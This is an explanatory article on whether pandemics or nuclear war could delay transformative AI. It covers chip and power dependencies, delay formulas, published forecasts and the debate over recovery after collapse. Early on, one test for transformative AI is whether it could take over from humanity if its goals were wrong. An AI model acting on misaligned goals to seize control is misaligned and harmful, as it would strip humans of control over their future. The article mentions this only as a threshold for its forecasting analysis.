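# Pandemics and nuclear war as causes of late transformative AI

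## How a pandemic or nuclear war could delay transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Companies are using specialised chips, large amounts of electricity, a small number of experts and a great deal of investors' money to try to build it. A severe pandemic or a nuclear war could take away some or all of these. If there were survivors, the catastrophe might delay transformative AI by a few years, decades or centuries, and the people who eventually built it would live in a different world from today's.

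### Terms

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has used "transformative AI" since 2016 to mean AI that causes a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Most readers thought it meant something smaller, so Muehlhauser (2019) charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*. The change after the industrial revolution is much larger on that chart than anything the Black Death or the two world wars produced. The philosopher Toby Ord offers tests that are easier to apply in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. For example, AI counts as transformative once it could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, or once it has doubled the world's rate of technological progress.

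AI timelines are forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. Ord argues that they should be probability distributions, because informed people disagree too much for anyone to defend a narrow range of years. His own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval that runs from 3 to 100 years ahead. This leaves roughly a 10% chance that transformative AI will take more than a century, and a pandemic or nuclear war is one possible cause of such a delay.

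A setback is a catastrophe that humanity survives but that lowers its technological or economic capacity enough to delay transformative AI by years or more. Suppose that AI would have arrived in year T, and that the catastrophe strikes earlier, in year S. (If it strikes after T, it is too late to delay anything.) Survivors need R years to regain the old level of technology, and from then on progress runs at a fraction v of its former pace. The delay D is then

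D = R + (T − S)(1/v − 1).

If AI was ten years off, rebuilding takes ten years and progress afterwards runs at half speed, the delay is twenty years, ten from rebuilding and ten from the slower pace. If AI was only two years off, the slower pace adds two years instead of ten. The formula is crude because it treats the remaining work as a fixed quantity, but it shows why the length of a delay depends on how close AI was when the disaster happened. If a limited war did little damage and governments responded by putting a lot of military funding into AI, v would exceed 1 and the war could bring AI forward.

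A collapse is a severe setback in which industry, government and long-distance trade break down over most of the world. The *civilizational collapse* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, uses a looser definition, under which a drastic and lasting fall in world population is enough on its own. A plague that killed half of humanity would then count as a collapse even if the survivors kept the factories running, though it would delay AI far less than losing the factories would.

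Recovery means regaining roughly the technological level held before the catastrophe, including the ability to make advanced chips. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use a weaker test for collapses that AI itself might cause. They ask only whether societies can regain enough capacity for a viable human future, whatever its institutions and technologies. A prosperous world without chip factories could pass their test and still never build transformative AI.

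Ord defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. The U.S. Code defines existential risk as only the potential for human extinction, and classes events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization" as global catastrophic risks, as quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank. A collapse from which a million survivors never recovered would therefore be existential under Ord's definition but not under the U.S. Code's.

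Extinction is a separate subject from delay, because nobody would be left to develop AI later. It is also much harder to cause than a setback. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a catastrophe could kill billions of people without causing extinction, because people live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees.

### What frontier AI needs

Frontier AI means the most capable systems of the day. In a January 2025 statement quoted by Forethought, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Providing those chips and that money depends on four requirements.

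Chips are the hardest to replace. A factory for the most advanced ones costs well over ten billion dollars, and the machines that print the finest patterns come from a single company, ASML in the Netherlands. Most of the factories that make such chips are in Taiwan. A war could disrupt this supply even if no nuclear weapons were used. Ord lists a Chinese invasion of Taiwan among the things that might happen by 2035, and notes that it would cut the West off from its biggest source of chips.

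Chip factories need a steady supply of electricity, and so do the data centres that use the chips. The largest data centres draw as much power as a city. AI development also depends on a small number of specialist researchers and engineers. Much of what they know is tacit knowledge, meaning skill they have not written down, and it is lost when they die or disperse. Finally, AI development needs investment. A rich economy can put tens of billions of dollars into a project that may not pay off for years, but a government that is trying to feed its population will spend the money on other things.

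None of these inputs can replace another, so the delay lasts until all of them are restored. Losing power stops AI work the same day, but if chip factories are lost, existing data centres can keep running for some years, until their chips wear out.

### What each catastrophe takes away

A pandemic kills some people, keeps others at home and closes borders, but it leaves buildings, machines and files intact. Nuclear war can also destroy these. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, summarises the effects of both. For a severe pandemic, it lists death and illness first, then economic and social disruption. For nuclear war, it lists hundreds of millions of direct deaths, billions of indirect ones, and the destruction of economic value that could reach hundreds of trillions of dollars. World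 output is a little over a hundred trillion dollars a year.

Intact machines help recovery from a pandemic only if enough people survive to run them. A chip factory that loses a twentieth of its staff can hire and train replacements. If nine in ten of the staff die, along with nine in ten of the people who supply its gases, spare parts and power, the factory will be unusable within a few years. Above some unknown death toll, a pandemic therefore destroys equipment too, through neglect.

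Nuclear war both kills people and destroys equipment, and it may do further damage through the climate. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, describes how. Detonations ignite cities, both through heat and through blast damage that starts secondary fires, and the fires give off soot. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly. But if intense fires carry it into the stratosphere, where air mixes little vertically, it can stay for years and block sunlight. Land then cools rapidly, which is called nuclear winter, and harvests suffer, including in countries that took no part in the war.

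Scientists are divided over how severely a nuclear war would affect the climate, according to Ross (2025) in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*. At the high end, Xia and colleagues (2022) found that climate disruption alone could bring famine to more than five billion people, according to *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026). The National Academies committee ran no models of its own and did not estimate outcomes for its four war scenarios, which involve 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. It found that many older studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than today's stockpiles hold, and that a country would more plausibly fire about half of its arsenal than all of it. Both findings suggest a war would produce less soot than early warnings assumed. However, the committee excluded radioactive fallout from its remit, so its account of the harm is incomplete.

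How long a nuclear war delays transformative AI may depend as much on how high the soot rises as on which targets are hit. Countries that no missile hits could keep their universities, steelworks and power stations, and could take over AI development. But they may lose these too if the soot rises high enough to make their harvests fail for several years.

### Three severities

It helps to sort setbacks by the length of the delay. The stories below are inventions, meant only to fix the scale.

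A pandemic like that of 1918, or a limited war, could delay transformative AI by years. In one hypothetical case, a new strain of influenza emerges in 2029 and kills about 2% of the world's population in eighteen months. Like the 1918 virus, it is unusually deadly to young adults, and AI laboratories lose people they cannot quickly replace. Chip factories run half their usual shifts. Stock markets fall, and two companies cancel data centres announced the year before. Buildings and equipment are intact, though, and by 2032 the shifts are full again and investors have returned. The systems that the laboratories had planned for 2030 appear in 2034.

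A nuclear war could delay transformative AI by decades if it wrecked the leading AI countries but spared some industrial ones. In one scenario, the United States, Russia and China fire about 2,000 warheads between them, some of them at East Asia's chip factories. Brazil, India and Australia escape direct attack and get through several bad harvests by rationing grain and slaughtering livestock. They still have engineers, mines, electricity and textbooks, but nobody there has ever run a factory for advanced chips, and the firms that sold the equipment are gone. Indian plants start by making chips like those of the 1990s and improve on them one generation at a time. They reach the level of 2026 forty-five years after the war.

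**A delay of centuries.** In this scenario, industry disappears everywhere. A war and the cold years after it kill most of humanity, and an epidemic spreads among the hungry survivors. Within a decade no power grid is working. Tens of millions of people live by farming, mostly in the southern hemisphere. Their grandchildren can read and salvage steel and copper from the ruins, but no one alive has seen a power station run. Coal-fired industry returns after two hundred years and electronics a century after that. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* (2022), Luisa Rodriguez examined roughly this situation and judged that survivors could re-industrialise, though perhaps significantly more slowly than their ancestors did, because they would have poorer access to resources and would have to relearn crucial skills. The essay's listing now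 marks it as outdated research.

The type of catastrophe does not determine how long the delay would be. A regional war could delay transformative AI by decades if it destroyed the chip factories, and an engineered virus far deadlier than influenza could delay it by centuries.

### A long collapse can still be reversible

The length of a delay and the chance of recovery are separate quantities, so even the most severe of the three outcomes need not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki write that capacities might stay reduced for generations or centuries while recovery remains possible throughout. In the last story above, civilization recovers after three hundred years.

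In their notation, p is the probability of the catastrophe, and Q is the probability that, if it happens, humanity still avoids every permanent outcome, meaning extinction, irreversible collapse and the permanent loss of human control over the future. The probability of an existential catastrophe by this route is p(1 − Q). The formula does not include recovery time, so with made-up values of 10% for p and 95% for Q, the result is 0.5% whether recovery takes thirty years or three hundred.

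In practice the two are probably linked. Each additional century exposes survivors to the risk of a second war or a new disease, and stored records decay in the meantime. A longer collapse may well lower Q, but anyone who claims this has to say what would be lost and why it could not be regained. Sienicki and Sienicki add that failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

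A short setback could also lead to an existential catastrophe. A military government might restore industry and technology within twenty years but then hold power permanently, leaving most people with no say in the future.

### Where people disagree

People who accept these definitions still disagree about how likely a setback is before transformative AI arrives. Willis and colleagues collected estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century that range from negligible to more than 80%. The likelihood of a setback depends just as much on AI timelines, because if transformative AI arrives in 2030, there is little time for a war to happen first.

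Researchers disagree about how long a pandemic or nuclear war would delay transformative AI. The length of the delay depends largely on whether surviving countries could rebuild a chip industry from books and salvaged equipment or would have to rediscover most of the technology.

Researchers also disagree about whether the later attempt at AI would be more dangerous than the first. Survivors might be warier of powerful technology and have more time to think. But they might also be poorer, trust one another less, and lack whatever earlier researchers had learned about making AI safe.

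They also disagree about what to fund. Money for food supplies, shelters and archives is useful only if a catastrophe happens before AI has transformed the world. Ord thinks society as a whole should hedge more against AI that comes early, when people are least prepared for it. But he suspects that specialists already working on AI risk may be betting on an early date rather than hedging against one. People who make that bet would neglect, among other things, preparations for rebuilding after a catastrophe.

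## Whether wars and pandemics account for much of the chance that AI arrives late

Ord's forecast gives roughly a 10% chance that transformative AI is more than a century away. It could take that long because AI is much harder to build than it now looks, because governments ban it and keep the ban in place, or because a war or pandemic wrecks the economy that would have funded it.

How much of the lateness to put down to catastrophe depends on how confident one is about everything else. Let p be the chance that AI would meet some deadline if no catastrophe happened, and let d be the chance that a catastrophe makes it miss a deadline it would otherwise have met. AI is then late with probability (1 − p) + pd. The first term covers the cases in which AI would have been late anyway, so catastrophe's share of the lateness is

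pd / (1 − p + pd).

With d fixed at 10%, the share varies enormously with p.

| Chance of AI in time if no catastrophe happens (p) | Chance that a catastrophe derails it (d) | Chance that AI is late | Share due to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 55% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 19% | 47% |
| 99% | 10% | 11% | 91% |

The best argument for treating catastrophes as a major cause of late AI applies to people who think a century of well-funded research would almost certainly succeed, but who still give some weight to AI arriving after 2126. Technical failure cannot explain much of that weight. A ban could, but every country able to build AI would have to enforce it for generations, whereas a collapse caused by a war or pandemic would delay AI without any enforcement.

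### Ten steps to AI by 2043

Most forecasters don't say how much of their uncertainty comes from wars and pandemics. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, did so in a 2023 entry for an Open Philanthropy forecasting contest. They asked whether "transformative AGI" would exist by 2043, meaning artificial general intelligence that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than a human would cost. This definition is much stricter than that of transformative AI, since a system could double the rate of technological progress without being able to do plumbing repairs for $25 an hour. Sanders said he would have given higher probabilities for a looser definition.

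They listed ten things that all had to go right, and estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had.

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Algorithms good enough for AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| A massive increase in chip and power production | 46% |
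| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% |

The product is 0.4%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war before 2043 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would delay AGI past that deadline at 75%. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance that war derails AGI. The 70% for war is therefore the chance of avoiding derailment, which includes cases where a severe war happens but doesn't cause AGI to miss the deadline. For pandemics, they allowed 5% for a natural one that would derail AI and 5% for an engineered one, leaving about 90%. They put the risk of a severe depression at about 0.5% a year, or 10% over twenty years, and assumed that roughly half of such depressions would cause AGI to miss the deadline.

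They also thought that a world on course for AGI would be more dangerous than an ordinary one, with a higher risk of war and engineered pandemics but a lower risk of natural pandemics. If they were right, catastrophes would tend to happen in worlds where AI was about to arrive, and a forecaster who based the risk of war on the historical average would set d too low.

But on their own numbers, catastrophes make little difference to the chance that AGI arrives late. The factors for war, pandemic and depression multiply to about 60%. Assuming that none of the three could delay AI would raise the estimated chance of AGI by 2043 from 0.4% to about 0.7%, so the chance that it does not arrive by then would fall from 99.6% to 99.3%. Regulation alone reduces the estimate as much as war does, and the requirement for low running costs reduces it by a factor of six, compared with 1.7 for the three catastrophes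 together.

The paper puts the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41%. Its forecast is late mainly because the engineering is expected to take a long time, even in a peaceful century.

### What has happened to the technical estimates

The technical half of the forecast is now more outdated than the rest. Critics said at the time that GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, could already write text for far less than a person charging $25 an hour. Since then, AI systems have become much better at programming, mathematics and research tasks, and a given level of performance has become much cheaper, so a forecaster starting again today would be unlikely to put the steps for algorithms, learning and running costs at 60%, 40% and 16%. Progress in software is weaker evidence about whether the world will have enough cheap robots, or enough factories and power stations, by 2043.

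Raising the technical estimates makes catastrophes matter more. Suppose, for illustration, that algorithms and fast learning are certain, that low running costs have an 80% chance, and that the other estimates in the table stay the same. The chance of transformative AGI by 2043 becomes about 8%, and without the three catastrophes it would be about 14%. The catastrophes' share of the chance that it arrives late rises from 0.3% to about 6%, and would rise further if the estimates for robots and chips were also raised.

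Allyn-Feuer and Sanders show that catastrophes are a minor cause of late AI for someone who already expects AI to be late, but they do not show that this is true in general.

### Most of the war risk is about Taiwan

The war estimate is the largest of the three, and most of it concerns a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The authors expected an invasion to drastically cut the supply of AI chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for many years. Sanders thought this would delay AGI by a handful of years rather than stop AI. He expected designers to have to move their work to another manufacturer, such as Samsung, while the industry built new factories.

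A delay of that kind barely counts as a setback. Outside Taiwan and perhaps some neighbouring countries, people would still have their governments, power grids, harvests and universities. Nobody would need to rebuild civilization, and stored food or archives of technical knowledge would do little to shorten the delay. Most of the 30% is therefore irrelevant to how often AI will be late because of a collapse.

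The Taiwan estimate was probably too high even under the paper's assumptions. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, pointed out in a forum reply that the estimate for war assumes the earlier steps have succeeded, including an enormous increase in chip production. If companies build factories all over the world to increase production, Taiwan will make a smaller share of the chips, and losing its production would do less damage. Sanders called this a great criticism and said that the estimate might rely too heavily on where factories were in 2023.

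### When late AI comes first and catastrophe second

An older account of late AI puts the causes in a different order. In the talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vernor Vinge (2007), a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, described futures without the "Singularity". This was his word for the point at which technology produces minds that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect. He was speaking to people interested in the next ten thousand years or so.

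In Vinge's account, AI fails because nobody works out how to write the software, and no war is needed to hold it back. Ambitious software projects collapse one after another, so customers stop paying for faster hardware that they cannot use. Chip makers slow down, and materials science research that depended on better computers also stagnates. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams and imagined ageing enthusiasts in 2040 still asking where the Singularity was.

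Catastrophe comes up only after this point, when humanity still has nuclear weapons and environmental problems that AI might have solved. Vinge sketched three ways things could go from there. In "A Return to MADness", named after the doctrine of mutually assured destruction, the great powers return to nuclear confrontation and eventually fight. "The Golden Age" is a long, peaceful and prosperous era with a smaller population. "The Wheel of Time" is a series of disasters and recoveries, some large and some small, in which archaeologists and people who salvage old software become important. Vinge found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age, and according to the Long Now Foundation, which hosted the talk, he thought it the most probable of the three.

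Catastrophes therefore matter in a way that a list of ten steps with a single deadline does not capture. If AI is technically hard and would not come until 2100, there are several more decades in which wars could happen. Each war could add to the delay, turning a moderate technical delay into a very long one. In the notation above, p and d are linked because whatever makes AI slow to build also makes a catastrophe more likely to happen first.

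The beginning of Vinge's story has not come true, however. He expected software to be the obstacle, but AI has advanced fastest in software. Vinge himself did not put much weight on the later parts. He still considered the Singularity the most likely future, barring catastrophe, and he said that "we know almost nothing" about the cycles of disaster and recovery, except that the worst could probably kill everyone.

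### Surveys that leave catastrophes out

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known large surveys of AI researchers, but it tells respondents to leave catastrophes out when they answer the headline question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. The headline question asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey first told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

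A nuclear war or a pandemic that killed a large part of the workforce would be a major negative disruption to science. The 2047 forecast assumes no such disruption, so it estimates p and leaves out d. It is therefore too early as the year by which AI is as likely as not to arrive, all things considered, and the size of the error depends on how likely the respondents think a catastrophe is.

The survey's 50% date is too early by an amount that depends on d. The survey's probability rises by an average of two percentage points a year between 2027 and 2047. If catastrophes derail a tenth of the arrivals that would otherwise be on time, the true chance by 2047 is 45%, and the 50% date is about three years later. If they derail 40%, the figure Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave for war, pandemic and depression together, the chance by 2047 is 30%, and the 50% date is well over a decade later.

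The same survey also asked some respondents when all occupations would become fully automatable, without the instruction about disruption. They gave this a 50% chance only by 2116, 69 years later than the date for the other question. Grace and colleagues list the missing instruction among the differences between the two questions, but they say that they do not know what accounts for the gap, so it may not show how long respondents expected wars and pandemics to delay AI.

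The instruction to assume no disruption cannot explain most of the gap between the forecasts for full automation and machine intelligence. Respondents gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037. A straight line between the two published points for machine intelligence gives about 30% by the same year. If disruption explained the whole gap, respondents would have to believe that a catastrophe would prevent two thirds of on-time arrivals within fourteen years of the survey. Even Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who took derailment more seriously than most, put its probability at 40% over twenty years.

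Question wording alone can produce gaps of this size. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability in a given year. The two halves put the 50% point for machine intelligence 17 and 34 years away, although both had read the same instruction. People asked about full automation had also just thought about surgeons, lorry drivers and the last job that a machine would learn to do, which may have made full automation seem more distant. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists the gap among the effects of framing.

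Leaving out the instruction also does not ensure that the 2116 figure accounts for catastrophe, because some respondents may have allowed for nuclear war while others may never have thought of it.

AI Impacts published another round in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the 50% date for machine intelligence has moved earlier, to 2042, and the date for all occupations to 2098. The article does not mention whether the questionnaire still includes the instruction about disruption. The earlier rounds used very similar questions, so it is reasonable to treat 2042 as another date for a world without catastrophes unless the questionnaire shows otherwise. The gap between the two questions has shrunk from 69 years to 56. This is weak evidence about war, since both dates moved earlier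 and the authors again say that the reason for the gap is unclear.

### Wars that might speed AI up

All of this assumes that wars and pandemics can only slow AI down. That seems roughly right for pandemics but is less clear for wars, because governments that are at war or fear one spend money on weapons without needing to make a profit.

The case that war would speed up AI is strongest if the war spares several industrial countries. If the United States and China fought and were both badly damaged, governments elsewhere might conclude that whoever had the best AI would be safest. Some people go further and argue that a nuclear war would delay AI for long only if it destroyed chip factories, data centres and power supplies along with the world economy. On this view, a nuclear exchange between two powers that left the rest of the developed world intact would not slow AI much, and might speed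 it up.

Others reply that war would do a lot of damage before anyone used a nuclear weapon against a city. China produces much of the world's industrial output, and the United States buys a large part of it. If trade between them stopped, both countries' economies and AI companies would suffer. Cyberattacks, or weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, could shut down both countries' power grids.

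A war over Taiwan is unlikely to speed up AI, at least at first, because military funding cannot make up for chips that nobody can produce. An arms race without a war is much more likely to do so, because it increases funding and urgency without destroying any factories.

A war's effect on AI timelines also depends on when it begins. One critic of the 2023 forecast guessed that an invasion of Taiwan had about a 20% chance of making AGI by 2043 more likely. He put the chance higher for a war that began by 2030 and close to zero for one that began in 2041, which makes sense because a crash programme to build factories takes many years to produce chips, while a loss of chips has an effect almost at once. His guess is compatible with the forecast's figures, which imply that a quarter of severe wars would not delay AGI past 2043.

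### The argument about "rerailment"

Ngo objected more generally that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had listed five kinds of extreme event that could knock the world off track for AGI, but none that could put it back on track. He called the missing possibility rerailment and proposed a model with three parts: the chance that the world is on track if nothing extreme happens, the chance that it then avoids derailment, and the chance that an extreme event puts it on track if it is not already.

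The first two come straight from the original table. The five technical steps multiply to about 1.06%, and the five derailment factors to about 37.7%. For the third, Ngo suggested three possible boosts, and gave each a 5% chance:

- an international race to build AGI, like the space race or the race for nuclear weapons
- a superintelligent but expensive AI that supplies the missing scientific breakthroughs
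- very rapid economic growth that floods AI with investment

The chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%. The total is then

0.0106 × 0.377 + 0.9894 × 0.143 ≈ 0.145.

Ngo rounded at intermediate steps and got 14.2%. With or without that rounding, the result is more than thirty times the original 0.4%, and almost all of it comes from worlds that were off track and got lucky.

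Sanders accepted the point. He replied that the two of them had not explicitly allowed for such scenarios, and that doing so was very reasonable and gave much higher numbers.

He may have conceded too much. The main difficulty, which Ngo himself raised, is that derailment could be far easier than rerailment. On the authors' estimates, a world on track for 2043 is usually only just on track, so a small delay would make it miss that date. A world off track is often decades behind, and a race or an investment boom would have to make up those decades.

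The size of this effect can be roughly estimated by treating the five technical steps as independent, each with the probability in the table. About 1% of worlds then achieve all five by 2043, about 10% miss exactly one, and 89% miss two or more. If a boost can rescue only a world that lacks only one thing, Ngo's 5% for each boost gives a total of about 1.8% instead of 14.5%.

Ngo would say that the calculation's weak point is its assumption that the steps are independent. He regards better algorithms, faster learning, lower running costs and better control of robots as aspects of one trend. If he is right, a single boost could supply several missing steps at once, and the true figure lies somewhere between 1.8% and 14.5%. But Sanders had said that the original estimates already allowed for early AI systems speeding up later research and attracting investment, so the expensive superintelligence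 and the investment boom are partly counted twice. The race between countries is the boost that most clearly adds something those estimates left out.

Ngo is right that the list was one-sided, and that even modest allowances for good luck rule out a forecast as low as 0.4%. With a 1% chance for each boost, his formula still gives 3.3%. But the authors were right about the direction. Losing any one input can delay AI, whereas a boost has to provide whatever is missing, so giving derailment and rerailment equal probabilities overstates the chance of rerailment.

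The dispute has little effect on how much catastrophes matter. Removing war, pandemic and depression from Ngo's model raises his total from 14.5% to 14.8%, the same increase of 0.3 percentage points as in the original. The increase is the same because his boosts put AI back on track only in scenarios where it was off track for technical reasons.

### Short timelines and long delays

The objection that has gained the most force since 2023 is that AGI may arrive before a catastrophe can delay it. Sanders conceded this during the same exchange. He and Allyn-Feuer had put the odds of derailment high because they thought that AGI, if it came by 2043, would come near the end of the period. If AGI turned out to be easy to build and could arrive early, he wrote, wars and pandemics would be much less likely to delay it past 2043.

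Their own figure of a 40% chance of severe war over twenty years corresponds to about 2.5% a year if the risk is constant, or about 10% over four years. So the AI progress that has raised p has also lowered d, and these changes have opposite effects on catastrophe's share of the lateness.

Whether wars account for much of the chance that AI arrives late depends on how late "late" is. Someone who thinks AI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2030 if nothing goes wrong, and who accepts the authors' rate of war and their 75% chance that a severe war causes delay, would put d at about 7%. Wars would then account for nearly 40% of the chance that AI misses 2030. But many of those wars would delay AI by only a few years. A war would have to delay AI by thirteen years or more to push it from 2030 past 2043, and an invasion of Taiwan probably would not. If the chance of a war that bad is 1%, and p for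 the later deadline is still 90%, the share drops to 8%.

Only a collapse could plausibly delay AI by a century. For collapses to account for half of Ord's 10% chance that AI arrives late, there would have to be about a 5% chance that a catastrophe far worse than either world war delays AI by more than a century.

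## The case that civilization would recover and build AI later

A collapse that delays AI by more than a century could also prevent it, if the survivors' descendants never rebuild an industrial society. Most of the few people who have studied this think the descendants would rebuild. Their argument has four steps: enough people survive to avoid dying out, they farm well enough to feed towns, the towns industrialise, and industry becomes advanced enough to make chips. Each step may take a long time, but natural disasters that could kill everyone are so rare that humanity probably has that time. The evidence is much better for the first two steps than for the last two.

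There is little research on this question. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation where Luisa Rodriguez has worked, suggests in its introduction to the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* that she may have spent more time on it than anyone else. She wrote two studies, one on extinction and one on stagnation.

### Enough people would survive

In the first study, Rodriguez asked whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. She counted an event as a collapse only if nearly all of the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power and effective government, failed at the same time for more than six months. She considered three catastrophes.

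| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | Fairly unlikely |

In the mildest case, she doubted that civilization would collapse. If it did, people would live on shop goods and food stocks for one to ten years, and many would die in fights over them. She expected tens of millions to learn to hunt, gather or farm before the supplies ran out.

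People who lack local knowledge can starve even where food is plentiful. Members of the Burke and Wills expedition died in parts of Australia where the local population was thriving. Rodriguez responds that between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers, who already know how to feed themselves. If half of them died in the catastrophe and only a tenth of the rest could keep farming, at least 50 million would still be farming.

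For the worse cases, Rodriguez's main argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose there are 800 groups of 10,000 people, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99% chance for each, it is 45%, but she finds it implausible that groups that large would almost always die out. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

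This calculation assumes, as she acknowledges, that what happens to one group does not affect the others. If there is a 5% chance that a single disease kills every group, the risk of extinction is at least 5% however many groups there are. She replies that catastrophes rarely affect the whole world equally. A nuclear winter could make farming impossible in the northern hemisphere and still spare parts of the southern. This is a good reply for nuclear war but a weaker one for an engineered virus that spreads widely before anyone falls ill.

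### Farming would probably return

The second study assumes a worse collapse, in which the survivors' descendants lose farming as well as industry and live by hunting and gathering. Rodriguez thought they would farm again within years if the climate allowed it. After the last glacial period ended 11,700 years ago, people in several regions invented farming independently within about 5,000 years of one another. This suggests that earlier people had mainly lacked a stable, mild climate.

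Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, is more doubtful that farming is easy to start. Modern humans have existed for around 200,000 years, so if it were easy, someone should have done it earlier. He agrees that climate might explain the delay. He allows about 2,000 years for the transition, roughly how long people in the Near East took to get from their first attempts to established agriculture.

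The first farmers had to turn wild grasses into wheat, whereas survivors would inherit the wheat and probably know how to grow it. Rodriguez's estimate therefore seems more accurate for a collapse that leaves seeds and some memory of farming, and Jehn's for one that destroys both.

Farming also has to produce a surplus. With the methods of the British agricultural revolution, one farm worker could feed five other people, who could then do other work. A society with poorer methods can get stuck because it has few people free to think of improvements and is too close to hunger to risk a harvest testing them. Rodriguez expected surviving books to prevent this, but she listed it among the ways she might be wrong.

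### Industry has started only once

The industrial revolution began in Britain and spread from there. This may be because it needed a rare combination of conditions, or because the world was already so connected by trade that other countries copied Britain before they could industrialise independently. We cannot tell from a single case which explanation is right.

Historians also disagree about what an industrial revolution requires. Some think a growing population with money to spend was enough, and that Rome or Song-dynasty China could have industrialised. Eleventh-century China had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery, and its farm output was growing faster than its population. Others think abundant natural resources are also necessary. A third group adds conditions that eighteenth-century Britain happened to meet all at once, such as high wages, cheap coal and a culture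 that encouraged invention.

Rodriguez handled the uncertainty by treating industrialisation as a random event whose waiting time follows an exponential distribution. If the average wait is m years, the chance that industry starts within t years is

1 − e^(−t/m).

She assumed that the chance of industrialising is the same in every century. Her best guess for the average wait, m, was 10,000 years from the start of farming, in which case 90% of imagined reruns of history would industrialise between 500 and 30,000 years after farming begins. For a pessimistic case, she assumed that Britain was lucky and that only a tenth of reruns would have industrialised as soon as it did, which raises the average wait to about 90,000 years.

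She next estimated how fast survivors would advance compared with their ancestors. A multiplier of 2 means twice as fast, and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Difference from the first time | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but leftover machines and materials | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Knowledge from books | 1.1 to 2 |
| Better health and faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 |
| Surviving institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method | 5 to 10 |
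| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 |

The low ends multiply to 2.7 and the high ends to 90. Dividing the average waits by these numbers gives her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years and her pessimistic estimate of 1,000 to 33,000 years. These are ranges for the average, so a particular recovery could take much longer. If the average is 3,700 years, one recovery in twenty takes more than 11,000 years.

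Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, and Rodriguez called the estimate of their effect very speculative. Without that effect, the best guess for recovery time becomes about 1,100 to 18,000 years. At the slow end, survivors would take longer than their ancestors did.

One reader replied to Rodriguez's essay that she was far too cautious. He expected survivors to reach the level of ancient Athens within 100 years and to industrialize within another 100. He reasoned that inventing things was the slow part the first time, and that survivors would already know that aeroplanes and cannons work.

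Jehn estimates a much slower recovery, taking about 5,000 years to go from hunting and gathering to a modern economy, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Half of that is for growing from a simple society to a complex one, which typically took 2,500 years in 23 regional histories. He allows 500 years for industrialisation. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, but it could copy countries that had already industrialised. Survivors would have some of the designs but nobody to sell them the machines, so industrialising might take them between 50 and 500 years.

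### Where the 97% comes from

Rodriguez put the chance of recovery between 97% and 99.99%. The calculation is a race between recovery, which takes m years on average, and extinction, which has a hazard rate of r (the chance that it happens in a given year, if it has not happened yet). If both follow exponential distributions, the chance that recovery comes first is

1 / (1 + rm).

For r she used 1 in 870,000, which Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall had derived as a likely upper limit on natural extinction risk from how long the genus *Homo* has survived. An average recovery time of 100 years gives 99.99%, but 33,000 years gives about 96%, slightly less than her 97%. She seems to have rounded the multiplier of 2.7 up to 3, which shortens the longest recovery time from 33,000 years to 30,000.

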